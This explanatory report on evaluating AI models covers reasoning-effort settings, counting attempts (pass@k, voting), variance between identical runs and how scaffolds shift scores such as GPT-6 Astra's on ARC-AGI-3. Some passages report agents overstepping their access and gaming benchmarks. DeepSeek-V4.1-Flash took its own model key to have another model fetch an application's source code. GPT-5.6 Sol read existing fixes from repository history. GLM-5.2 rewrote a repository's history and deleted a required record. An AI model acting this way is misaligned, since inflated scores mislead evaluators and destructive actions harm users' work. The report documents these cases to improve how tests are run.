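| Claude Opus 5 | high → max | 25% → 32% | $591 → $902 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium → high | 28% → 23% | $175 → $191 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | medium → max | 10% → 20% | $158 → $782 |
| Grok 4.6 | high → extra high | 15% → 17% | $254 → $395 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | high → max | 12% → 17% | $23 → $33 |

"High" is the top setting for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the default for Claude Fable 5.1, which also has higher levels. It is the lowest setting with reasoning on for GLM-5.2, which Sun and colleagues tested. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 Flash run at "max" unless the user changes it. A chart of models at their default settings would therefore compare some at their maximum with others at a middle setting.

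The "max" setting is no more uniform. Kryukov and colleagues found that it multiplied reasoning tokens per step by about three to eight for OpenAI's models, while adding about 60% for Claude Opus, 25% for Grok and 3% for Gemini. Gemini's flat result is weak evidence about whether more reasoning helps that model, because the setting produced hardly any extra reasoning.

Effort labels also change between model generations. "High" was the top setting of OpenAI's gpt-oss, but GPT-5.6 has "xhigh" and "max" above it. Anthropic offers "extra high" only from Opus 4.7 onwards. In DeepSeek's V4 models, "max" came with a special instruction and its own training set-up. In V4.1-Flash, "max" is effort number 100, "high" is 75 and "low" is 50, halfway up the scale.

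### What extra effort buys

Sun and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of effort settings, in October 2026. They tested three sizes of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, changing the effort while keeping the tasks, prompts and scaffold the same. Each model attempted the 30 competition mathematics problems in AIME 2026 ten times at every setting, and the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond four times. The models also worked as agents, with one run per task, on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro.

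These rows give scores in per cent and show how differently the scores changed across settings. A dash marks a setting that the model lacks or that Sun and colleagues did not run.

| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AIME | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | – |
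| Kimi K3, Terminal-Bench | – | 77.5 | – | 80.9 | – | 73.0 |
| Inkling, Terminal-Bench | 42.7 | 31.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 | – | 37.1 |

On AIME and GPQA, more reasoning effort nearly always raised scores, though each increase helped less than the one before. The pattern was much less consistent on the agent benchmarks. Inkling did best on Terminal-Bench with reasoning turned off, and Kimi K3 did worst at its highest setting, which is also its default.

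Costs rose far more reliably than scores. To isolate cost, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every setting, where extra effort could not improve the result. On these tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such a task rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh. Longer reasoning accounted for only part of this increase. The agent also called the model 28.4 times per task instead of 14.7, and each call processed the growing history again. Switching reasoning off did not reliably save money. On tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the run without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

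Raising reasoning effort can add more to a score when the model has more room to improve. When DeepSeek raised the effort number of V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100, its score on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. On GPQA Diamond, where it already scored near 90%, the gain was 1.3 points. Settings between 60 and 80 gave most of the benefit and used less than half as many tokens as the maximum setting.

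The effort curve also depends on the scaffold, so a curve measured in one scaffold is a poor guide to the same model in another. DeepSeek ran V4.1-Flash at a range of effort numbers on two coding benchmarks, using Claude Code, mini-SWE and the minimal mode of its DeepSeek Harness. In all six combinations of scaffold and benchmark, average output grew with every increase in effort. The pass rate improved overall, but most of the curves had plateaus or dips at intermediate settings. On DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of long software tasks, Claude Code had the flattest curve, while DeepSeek Harness started lowest, gained the most and used the most tokens to do so.

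### Which differences could be chance

Many of the dips and rises in these results are small enough to be noise. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. An agent must write an input that makes a real program take a particular branch in its code. In one mode, the agent gets feedback from a checker on how close it has come, and in the other it gets none. Shi and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in Claude Code on 60 tasks, once per task at each of three effort settings in both modes.

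| GLM-5.1, tasks passed out of 60 | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 15 (25.0%) | 17 (28.3%) | 23 (38.3%) |
| Without feedback | 4 (6.7%) | 2 (3.3%) | 11 (18.3%) |

If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two pass rates p and q is:

√(p(1 − p)/60 + q(1 − q)/60)

With feedback, the pass rate rises 13.3 points from low to high effort, with a standard error of 8.4 points. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to +30 points, so the whole gain could be due to chance. The 3.3-point difference between low and medium could easily be due to chance too. At pass rates around 30%, two settings tested on 60 tasks each need to differ by about 16 points, or ten tasks, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A 13.3-point gain would need about 95 tasks per setting to reach two standard errors, and a 3.3-point gain would need about 1,400.

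The counts without feedback are too small for this formula, but Fisher's exact test works for small counts. It gives the probability that a random division of the same passes between two settings would be at least as uneven. That probability is 0.68 for low against medium, 0.10 for low against high and 0.016 for medium against high. Only the last is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and multiplying it by six, because the table contains six such comparisons, raises it to about 0.10. Shi and colleagues conclude that effort and performance do not rise together in both modes, but that conclusion rests on a dip of two tasks.

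Because all the settings were tested on the same 60 tasks, a more sensitive test can compare two settings using only the tasks on which their results differ. With feedback, high effort passed eight more tasks than low effort. If high effort passed ten tasks that low effort failed, and failed two that low effort passed, the probability of a split this uneven by chance is 0.04. If the counts were eleven and three, the probability is 0.06. Readers can't tell from the totals which happened, so testers should publish the result for each task.

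The same caution applies to the other experiments. In the Rails tests, Luna's rise from 0 to 16 solved runs is far more than chance would explain, and Astra's rise from 21 to 32 is about two standard errors. The other changes, including Gemini's fall from 17 to 14, are smaller than that. These estimates are rough because three attempts at one ticket tend to succeed or fail together. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol lost eight tasks and gained five when Sun and colleagues raised its effort from high to xhigh. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. When they repeated runs on another benchmark, such losses occurred about as often as chance would predict. Their results are strong evidence that extra effort can be wasted, but much weaker evidence that it does harm.

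### Why a curve can flatten or fall

Some curves bend for reasons other than noise. Usually, the remaining tasks need something that extra reasoning can't supply, such as a missing fact. Models also tend to stick with an early mistake. When Carlon and colleagues let Qwen3-14B continue from a wrong early answer, it ended on the same wrong answer in 36% to 56% of cases.

Overthinking means reasoning past the point where it helps, and in an agent it can undo finished work. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to clean up a code repository. At maximum effort, GLM-5.2 checked its work more but also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record that the grader required. Its run at a lower setting passed. Sun and colleagues also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that evaluates AI agents, where higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. The highest setting therefore may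 not give the highest score, although these results don't show how much of the loss came from overthinking and how much from limits.

Effort also changes how agents use their tools, which can inflate a score. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, some repositories contain the correct fix in their history. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access, the model scored 59.1% at both settings. The 44 tasks are too few to show that extra effort didn't help, but much of the original gain probably came from reading the existing fixes.

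Kryukov and colleagues saw a more dramatic version with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. At maximum effort, it first solved 22 of 60 runs, which would have put it second among the models they tested. But 14 of those successes came from runs in which the agent had taken the key that connected it to its own model and used it to have another model search the web for the application's source code. The agent did this in 22 runs overall. After the testers closed this loophole, it solved 10. A steep rise in score with effort is therefore a reason to read the transcripts before crediting the model.

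### Choosing what to run and report

Using **a single setting** takes the least testing, and it is often right for a customer, who can test with the setting and limits they will use. It works badly for comparing companies. Running every model at "high" is unfair because "high" is one model's maximum and another's lowest reasoning level.

The default is more likely to be what users receive, since many never change it. It also reflects each company's balance of quality, speed and cost. But a company can change the default without changing the weights, and a poor default can obscure a model's capability, as it did with Luna. Testers who use the default should record its value on the day of the test, because the word "default" won't identify the setting later.

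To find out what the weights can do, an evaluator should start with the maximum reasoning effort and raise the token, time and cost limits to match. The next setting down is also worth running, since the maximum sometimes scores lower. However, reporting the best score from several settings tends to overstate performance. If five settings were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of six points, the highest score would on average be about seven points too high. Rerunning the highest-scoring setting, ideally on new tasks, and reporting the new score removes most of that error.

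Reporting the whole curve, with the cost of each point, is useful to the most readers. A customer can find the best score for a given budget, and someone interested in maximum ability can see whether the scores have levelled off. Readers can also compare systems at equal cost, which effort labels don't allow. In the Rails tests, Luna at maximum solved 27% for $29, while Fable 5.1 at its default solved 32% for $548. Reports should give token counts as well as dollar figures, because prices change.

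Measuring a full curve is expensive. Sun and colleagues spent about $14,000 in all, yet they left out the "max" setting for the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5, used only 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and ran each agent task once per setting. Five settings with one run each can produce a curve whose bends are mostly noise. On a fixed budget, repeated runs at two or three settings will often be more informative than single runs at every setting.

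A customer who can check answers reliably can also start each task at the lowest effort and retry only the failures at the highest. When Sun and colleagues did this on Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 88.6%, compared with 83.0% at a fixed xhigh setting, and the cost was 17.4% lower. This is a sensible way to run a product, but the 88.6% is not comparable with a score from one attempt, because the agent got a second try at every task it had failed.

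## Counting attempts and choosing among answers

Retrying failed tasks can raise a success rate, and some published scores allow many retries. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B plan 183 disaster-response jobs by linking software tools together. The model's first plan was correct for 58% of the jobs. When it wrote 34 plans per job, at least one was correct for 87% of the jobs, but a vote among the plans chose a correct one for only 70%. All three figures describe the same weights, so a score needs to be reported with the number of attempts and the rule that turned them into one result.

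### Five ways to count

Suppose a model attempts one mathematics problem ten times. It gives the correct answer, 12, three times. It also answers 17 four times and gives three other wrong answers once each.

| Rule | What it counts | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) | One answer | 30% chance of being right |
| Average over repeated runs | The share of all attempts that are right | 30% |
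| pass@2 | Whether at least one of two attempts is right | 53% |
| Majority vote | The most common answer | Wrong, because 17 wins |
| Best-of-10 | The answer that a selector picks | Depends on the selector |

An average over repeated runs estimates the same quantity as a single attempt, but with less noise. Majority vote, often called consensus, works best when answers are short enough to match exactly. In best-of-n, the selector can be a set of software tests, a person or another model. Even a perfect selector can't score higher than pass@n, because it can only choose a correct answer if the model produced one.

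Developers often publish more than one of these figures. In its launch post for o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) used shaded bars for the results of majority votes over 64 samples. For o4-mini with a Python tool, OpenAI (2025) reported 99.5% pass@1 and 100% "consensus@8" on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts therefore has about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of succeeding at least once in six.

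Testers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the c correct ones and use the standard estimator:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n contain no success. In the mathematics example, n is 10, c is 3 and k is 2, which gives 1 − 21/45, or 53%. Putting the observed success rate into the simpler formula gives 1 − 0.7² = 51%. On average, this shortcut gives too low an estimate. For the estimator, n must be at least k, and a larger n makes it less noisy.

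The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. To calculate it, a tester needs the number of successes on each task, not just the average success rate. If a model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, its single-attempt accuracy and its pass@6 are both 10%. Assuming a 10% success rate on every task would wrongly give a pass@6 of 47%.

Pass@k is a fair measure of usefulness only when someone can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with good tests can run six versions of a program and keep one that passes, and a mathematician can do the same with a proof checker. A patient who receives six diagnoses, one of them correct, is not much better off. For that patient, the more relevant figure is accuracy on a single attempt, or accuracy when a stated rule selects the final answer.

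A system can also generate more answers than it submits. According to *BDH-CQ* (2026), the ARC-AGI leaderboard accepts two answers per task and counts the task as solved if either is right. A system can generate hundreds of candidates before submitting two, and its result can still be reported as pass@2.

### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

ARC Prize announced its first results for o3 at OpenAI's preview of the model in December 2024. The test was ARC-AGI-1, in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives the scores as 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024.

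ARC Prize called these runs "low compute" and "high compute", names that are easy to mistake for reasoning-effort settings. According to Dataconomy (2025), the high-compute run used 172 times as much computing as the low-compute run. It also used 171 times as many samples, so almost all the extra computing went into more attempts rather than longer reasoning in each one. The score rose by about 12 points, or roughly five points for every tenfold increase in samples.

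If the leaderboard's usual limit of two answers applied, some procedure had to reduce the samples to two, so neither score was pass@6 or pass@1,024. The selection procedure therefore affected the score, but ARC Prize's later analysis of o3 doesn't name it.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* puts the two runs at $26 and $4,560 per task, while *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) puts them at $200 and $20,000. OpenAI had not announced a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it. Ord (2025) pointed out in April that ARC Prize had raised its estimate for the smaller run from $20 to $200 per task, though the run had not changed.

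The estimate could affect whether a result qualified for a leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes a limit of $10,000 in API credits for each entry on the public leaderboard. ARC Prize accepted the six-sample run as eligible. The 100 tasks in the semi-private set would have cost $2,600 at $26 per task, but $20,000 at $200 per task, which is twice the limit.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it on the same semi-private set. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks, with 82% accuracy. ARC Prize kept that result off the leaderboard because the model had answered too few tasks, and said the 82% was probably inflated because the answered tasks tended to be easier. Counting the 63 missing tasks as failures would have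 lowered the score to about 30%.

The name "o3-preview" now distinguishes the December system from the released one. Dataconomy reported before the release that the leaderboard originally marked o3 as a preview because its official price was unknown. ARC Prize published a list of differences between the two systems only after the release.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was tuned for chat and other products and was a different model from o3-preview. It also said that the released version did not offer the level of computing used in December. OpenAI stated that training for o3-preview had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but that it had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark.

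Both systems faced the same test questions, so a change of questions can't explain the lower scores. The systems also differed in other ways, but the evidence does not show how much each difference contributed to the fall from 76% to 53%. Testing both models with the same number of samples and the same selection rule would at least have separated the effect of the sampling budget from that of the model.

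### o3 on FrontierMath

The second dispute concerned FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In OpenAI's December demonstration, o3 scored just over 25%, while earlier models scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's chart also showed a lower score for o3, below 10%, with no explanation of the difference. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own result for the released model, which was about 10% according to Crouse (2025).

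OpenAI's relationship with the benchmark made the gap look worse. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the questions, and had the solutions to all but a 50-question holdout set. According to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's report was accurate but said the institute could not vouch for it before running an independent test. The later 10% score doesn't show that the 25% score was false, because the two tests differed in several ways.

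OpenAI's explanation was that the model had changed. Candid.Technology reported that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released version for speed and practical use, making it "more cost efficient" and more useful in general. That fits what OpenAI told ARC Prize, so the change of model is well established, but the number of points lost because of it is not.

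Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three further causes: a stronger scaffold at OpenAI, more computing during the test, or a different set of problems. OpenAI used 180 problems, so a score of 25% means 45 correct answers. Epoch AI used 290. If the 290 included all 180, a model that solved only those 45 would still have scored 15.5%. That is about three standard errors above Epoch AI's result, so the extra problems probably don't explain the whole gap. The argument is weaker if some of the 45 were not among the 290.

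Results for o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in January 2025, suggest that the scaffold and the amount of computing also mattered. OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when it could use Python. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares this with 20% when the model had eight tries and 11% in Epoch AI's own scaffold. Extra attempts can't explain the 32%, because it is a first-attempt score. The post also relays Glazer's comment that OpenAI's results depended on far longer reasoning than users could get.

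Epoch AI's token budget may also have held scores down. Epoch increased the budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were exceeding it more often. However, nobody has published a run of o3 that separates the effects of scaffold and computing from that of the model.

Neither score is comparable with a current FrontierMath result, because Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark in June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that version addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

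### How much identical runs differ

A tester should know how much scores vary between identical runs before looking for a cause of any gap between two scores. Sun, Lin and colleagues measured this variation in *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), using small open-weight reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model. They ran each model 64 times on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without changing anything. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, averaged 31.2%, but its individual runs ranged from 20.0% to 43.3%.

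A model with 7 billion weights averaged 54.4% and ranged from 36.7% to 70.0%. The smaller model's best run beat the larger model's worst run, even though their averages were 23 points apart. The averages were much steadier. When the researchers repeated the set of 64 runs, no model's average on any of three benchmarks moved by more than 1.4 points.

Each run starts from a seed, a number that sets the sequence of random choices the software makes. Fixing the seed makes a run easier to reproduce, but repeating a fixed-seed run adds little information. The researchers did repeated runs with each of 16 seeds on each of the three benchmarks, giving 48 series per model. For the smallest model, the score in 37 of those series never changed after the first run. Each repeat needs a new seed, because an average of fixed-seed runs mostly counts the same result several times.

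Some choices in the test setup shift the score in a consistent direction, and extra runs won't average them out:

- Moving the instruction from after the question to before it changed AIME scores by less than two points.
- Using another version of the AIME dataset, which handled the figures in the problems differently, changed scores by up to 3.9 points.
- Changing the order of the options or the position of the correct answer in GPQA Diamond mostly changed scores by more than five points. The models did best when the correct answer always came first.

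The number of runs a tester needs depends on how much the scores vary. Sun, Lin and colleagues recommend this formula:

N ≥ (z × s / ε)²

N is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of the score between runs, and ε is the margin of error the tester will accept. For 90% confidence, z is 1.645. The tester makes a first batch of runs, calculates s, and makes more runs if N is larger than the batch. For the smallest model on AIME 2024, a one-point margin takes 93 runs, which implies that s is about 5.9 points. A two-point margin takes 24 runs. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, a one-point margin takes only 26 runs.

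These margins account for chance variation between runs, but not for the choice of problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and another 30 of the same kind might suit the model better or worse. For a model that gets 31% right, a single run on a new set of 30 has a standard error of about 8.4 points. Removing the 5.9 points due to run-to-run chance leaves √(8.4² − 5.9²), or about six points, due to the choice of problems. Only more problems would reduce that uncertainty, even after thousands of runs on the same 30.

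### Checking whether a search method helped

When a system makes many attempts, its developers may credit a higher score to the method that organises them. Tree search, for example, is meant to explore several lines of reasoning and continue the promising ones. Chen and colleagues tested whether the method itself accounted for its results on their 183 planning jobs. The table shows their counts for GPT-4o-mini, which wrote 32 plans per job in the first three rows.

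| Method | Jobs with a correct plan among the candidates | Jobs where the vote chose a correct plan | Tokens per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent plans, ordinary prompt | 139 | 121 | 238,000 |
| Tree search | 153 | 131 | 242,000 |
| Independent plans, tree search's prompt | 154 | 129 | 242,000 |
| Search with five kinds of reasoning step | 146 | 123 | 239,000 |

Tree search found 153 correct plans, 14 more than ordinary sampling, for almost the same number of tokens. But independent sampling with the tree-search prompt found 154, so the prompt explains the gain at least as well as the tree does. This version of tree search wrote each plan in full without using the earlier ones, which made it independent sampling too. Matching the token counts would not have revealed this, because they were already almost equal.

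The method in the last row, which did adapt to earlier steps, was not significantly different from ordinary sampling on GPT-4o-mini and found significantly fewer correct plans on Qwen3.5-9B. Chen and colleagues don't conclude from this that tree search is useless. The study covers one benchmark and two fairly weak models, and other forms of search could do better.

The vote lost more correct answers than the choice of method did. In each set of candidates, it passed over a correct plan on 18 to 34 jobs. On one job, a wrong plan received 25 of 32 votes although a correct plan was available. Voting removes scattered mistakes but reinforces those the model makes repeatedly. Of 60 losses the researchers examined, 57 involved a real planning error, such as the wrong tool, and three came from overly strict grading.

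A more careful selector did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues gave a model the tool specifications and asked it to choose among the three plans with the most votes. The model corrected 90 of the vote's wrong decisions but overturned 175 correct ones. Because the vote had been right in 1,141 cases across the test sets, overturning 15% of them outweighed the 90 corrections.

A very strong system can still include a selection step. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver that generates many candidates and uses a judging stage to choose among them. The solver scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set at $38.99 per task. At the time, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task. To measure how much the judge contributed, a tester would have to replace it with a simple vote over the same candidates.

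### What to record about attempts

A score based on several attempts needs a few details beside it:

- **Attempts:** the number of samples the system generated for each task and the number of answers it submitted. For o3-preview's larger run, the first number was 1,024.
- **Selection rule:** for example pass@k, majority vote or best-of-n, including how the rule breaks ties. In some of Chen and colleagues' runs, ties alone cost six or seven correct plans.
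- **Selector:** the person, program or model that chose, with its prompt and the information it could see. A selector that can see the benchmark's own answers or hidden tests turns best-of-n into pass@n.
- **Discarded attempts:** timeouts, failed requests, retries and excluded tasks. Epoch AI marked 21 of 290 problems wrong for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro after repeated API errors. The published score was 10%, but it could have been as high as 17% if the model had solved all of them.
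- **Total tokens:** everything the system generated or read, including rejected candidates and the selector's work. Chen and colleagues once built a set of candidates from two runs. The candidates they kept accounted for 232,000 tokens per job, but the two runs had used 414,000.
- **Cost:** the amount in dollars, with the prices and their date. *BDH-CQ* calculates that its small puzzle-solving system was 57 times cheaper per task than GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort. After OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, the ratio was 11.
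- **Interval:** the number of complete runs, their average and a confidence interval, with a statement of whether it covers only chance between runs or also the choice of questions. When the system votes over 64 samples, one complete run means all 64 samples and the vote. Sixty-four samples that produce one voted score are a single run, and they don't show how much that score would change if the tester repeated the whole procedure.

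## Choosing and describing the scaffold

The main difference between the setups behind GPT-6 Astra's two headline scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, was how much of its own earlier work the scaffold let the model keep. The number of attempts doesn't explain the gap, because ARC Prize makes a single run at each setting. Reasoning effort can't explain it either, since the lower score came from the higher effort setting.

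### What a scaffold decides during a run

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model takes as well as whether it completes each level. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. To score 100%, a model has to complete every level in no more actions than the baseline.

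At each turn, the scaffold converts the state of the game into text, here a 64-by-64 grid and a list of legal actions, and then interprets the model's reply. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the official software accepts either ordinary text that names an action or a structured reply with exactly one action. If a structured reply is invalid, the software prompts the model again. A stricter scaffold could count the same error as a wasted move.

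The model keeps nothing between requests. Anything it seems to remember is text that the scaffold or the provider's API has supplied again. A reasoning model may write a long trace before choosing a move, and the scaffold can keep or drop that trace for the next request. With closed models, the tester usually can't see the trace, so the provider has to preserve it. In OpenAI's Responses API, for instance, a program sends the ID of the previous response and OpenAI restores the reasoning.

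Long runs outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. A grid has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI's models read the grids at about one token per character, so a window of 175,000 tokens holds at most 42 grids. When the window fills, the scaffold has to shorten the history. Rolling truncation deletes the oldest messages, while compaction replaces them with a summary.

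Some scaffolds store the history outside the model's context window. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that keeps confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that persist across context windows. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winners of the contest's paper track keep a complete record of the game and let the model search it with code.

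Tools change what the agent can do. ARC Prize disables them by default, but it also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold with a sandbox for running code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

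A run also needs a limit on actions, time or money, because a stuck agent may not stop until it reaches one. Frieder's system had nine hours on one graphics processor. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs that ARC Prize published cost more, so the policy doesn't show when those runs would have stopped.

### Two API settings and a tripled score

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with an official scaffold that had no tools and gave every model the same instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize went through the public runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why models did so badly. It wrote a correct strategy for each game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy.

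GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had finished Pokémon FireRed. ARC Prize's analysis prompted the company to examine Sol's runs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of past moves with brief notes. It also used rolling truncation, dropping the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move, and in long conversations it had to do so without the earliest part of the record.

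OpenAI ran Sol again with retained reasoning and compaction, both of which it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. At maximum effort, Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company says Sol improved because it could build on its earlier conclusions, so it needed less reasoning per move and could stick to a strategy for longer.

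The two settings together made a large difference in the experiment, but OpenAI gives no separate score for either one. The new scaffold also counted its 175,000 limit in tokens instead of characters, although OpenAI says the two are roughly equivalent for text that consists mostly of grids. And OpenAI was testing its own model, on games that anyone can study.

Five days earlier, Claude Opus 5 had set the official record at 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* put that figure next to Sol's 38.3%. This is a poor comparison because Opus 5 had played the semi-private games in the official scaffold at high effort, while Sol had played the public games in OpenAI's scaffold at max effort.

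ARC Prize first replied that its official scores used a standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. François Chollet, its co-founder, then narrowed the restriction. He ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose API settings if the provider had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and offered them to every API user. He conceded that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but found this tolerable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

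### GPT-6 Astra in both scaffolds

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds in September. The Standard scaffold offers the same minimal interface to every provider and carries forward whichever notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six effort settings in each scaffold, and decided to report and label both kinds of result from then on.

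| Effort | Standard: score, cost | Provider Adapter: score, cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |

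Going from "none" to "max" adds 27.5 points in the Standard scaffold and 1.9 in the Provider Adapter. Changing the scaffold adds 61.5 points at "none" and 35.9 at "max". The two effects interact, so the size of each depends on the other setting. If they added up, Astra at "max" in the adapter would score 35.2 + 27.5 + 61.5, or 124.2%, which is impossible. The average gap between the scaffolds is about 54 points, but no row of the table has that gap.

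Much of the interaction comes from the ceiling at 100%. In the adapter, Astra had only 3.3 points left to gain at "none", and maximum effort recovered 1.9 of them, or 58%. In the Standard scaffold it recovered 27.5 of the missing 64.8, or 42%. So the adapter column doesn't show that reasoning is useless once a model has a good memory. These games were by then too easy for Astra to show much benefit, and with one run per setting, 1.9 points could be chance anyway. (The same goes for the 99.9% at "high", which is the best of six scores in a narrow band.)

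In the row for "none", the adapter still adds 61.5 points. If that setting really turns reasoning off, the adapter has no hidden reasoning to preserve, so compaction or some other difference between the two interfaces must account for most of the gap there. Runs with only one of the two features switched on would identify the cause, but ARC Prize has not published any.

The 17.5% score for "low" in the Standard scaffold, half the score for "none", is harder to explain. One possibility is that a model with no private reasoning does its working in the visible reply, which the scaffold can keep, while a model at low effort does some of it in a trace that the scaffold discards. This is a guess, and ARC Prize's post does not discuss the dip. The 17.7-point gap looks large for chance, but each score comes from a single run, so testers should repeat both settings before trying to explain the difference.

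With the adapter, each step up in effort made the run cheaper, whereas in the coding tests described earlier more effort nearly always cost more. Costs in the Standard column are less regular, but "max" was still its cheapest run as well as its best. This is probably because the scaffold resends a long history with every action, so a model that thinks harder and needs fewer actions can cost less overall. The adapter was cheaper than Standard at every effort setting. On the games that Astra solved in both scaffolds, across the public and semi-private sets, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

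### Why 99.9% and 7.8% are not a pair

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" but doesn't name the scaffold in that sentence. News reports compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) objected that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard scaffold, and admitted that The Next Web had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

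The two figures differ by 92.1 points. With both models in the Standard scaffold at maximum effort, Astra leads by 54.9 points, 62.7% to 7.8%. The other 37.2 points come from moving Astra to the adapter and using the effort setting that scored best there. This breakdown assumes that ARC Prize's Standard scaffold in September worked like its official one in July, as their descriptions suggest.

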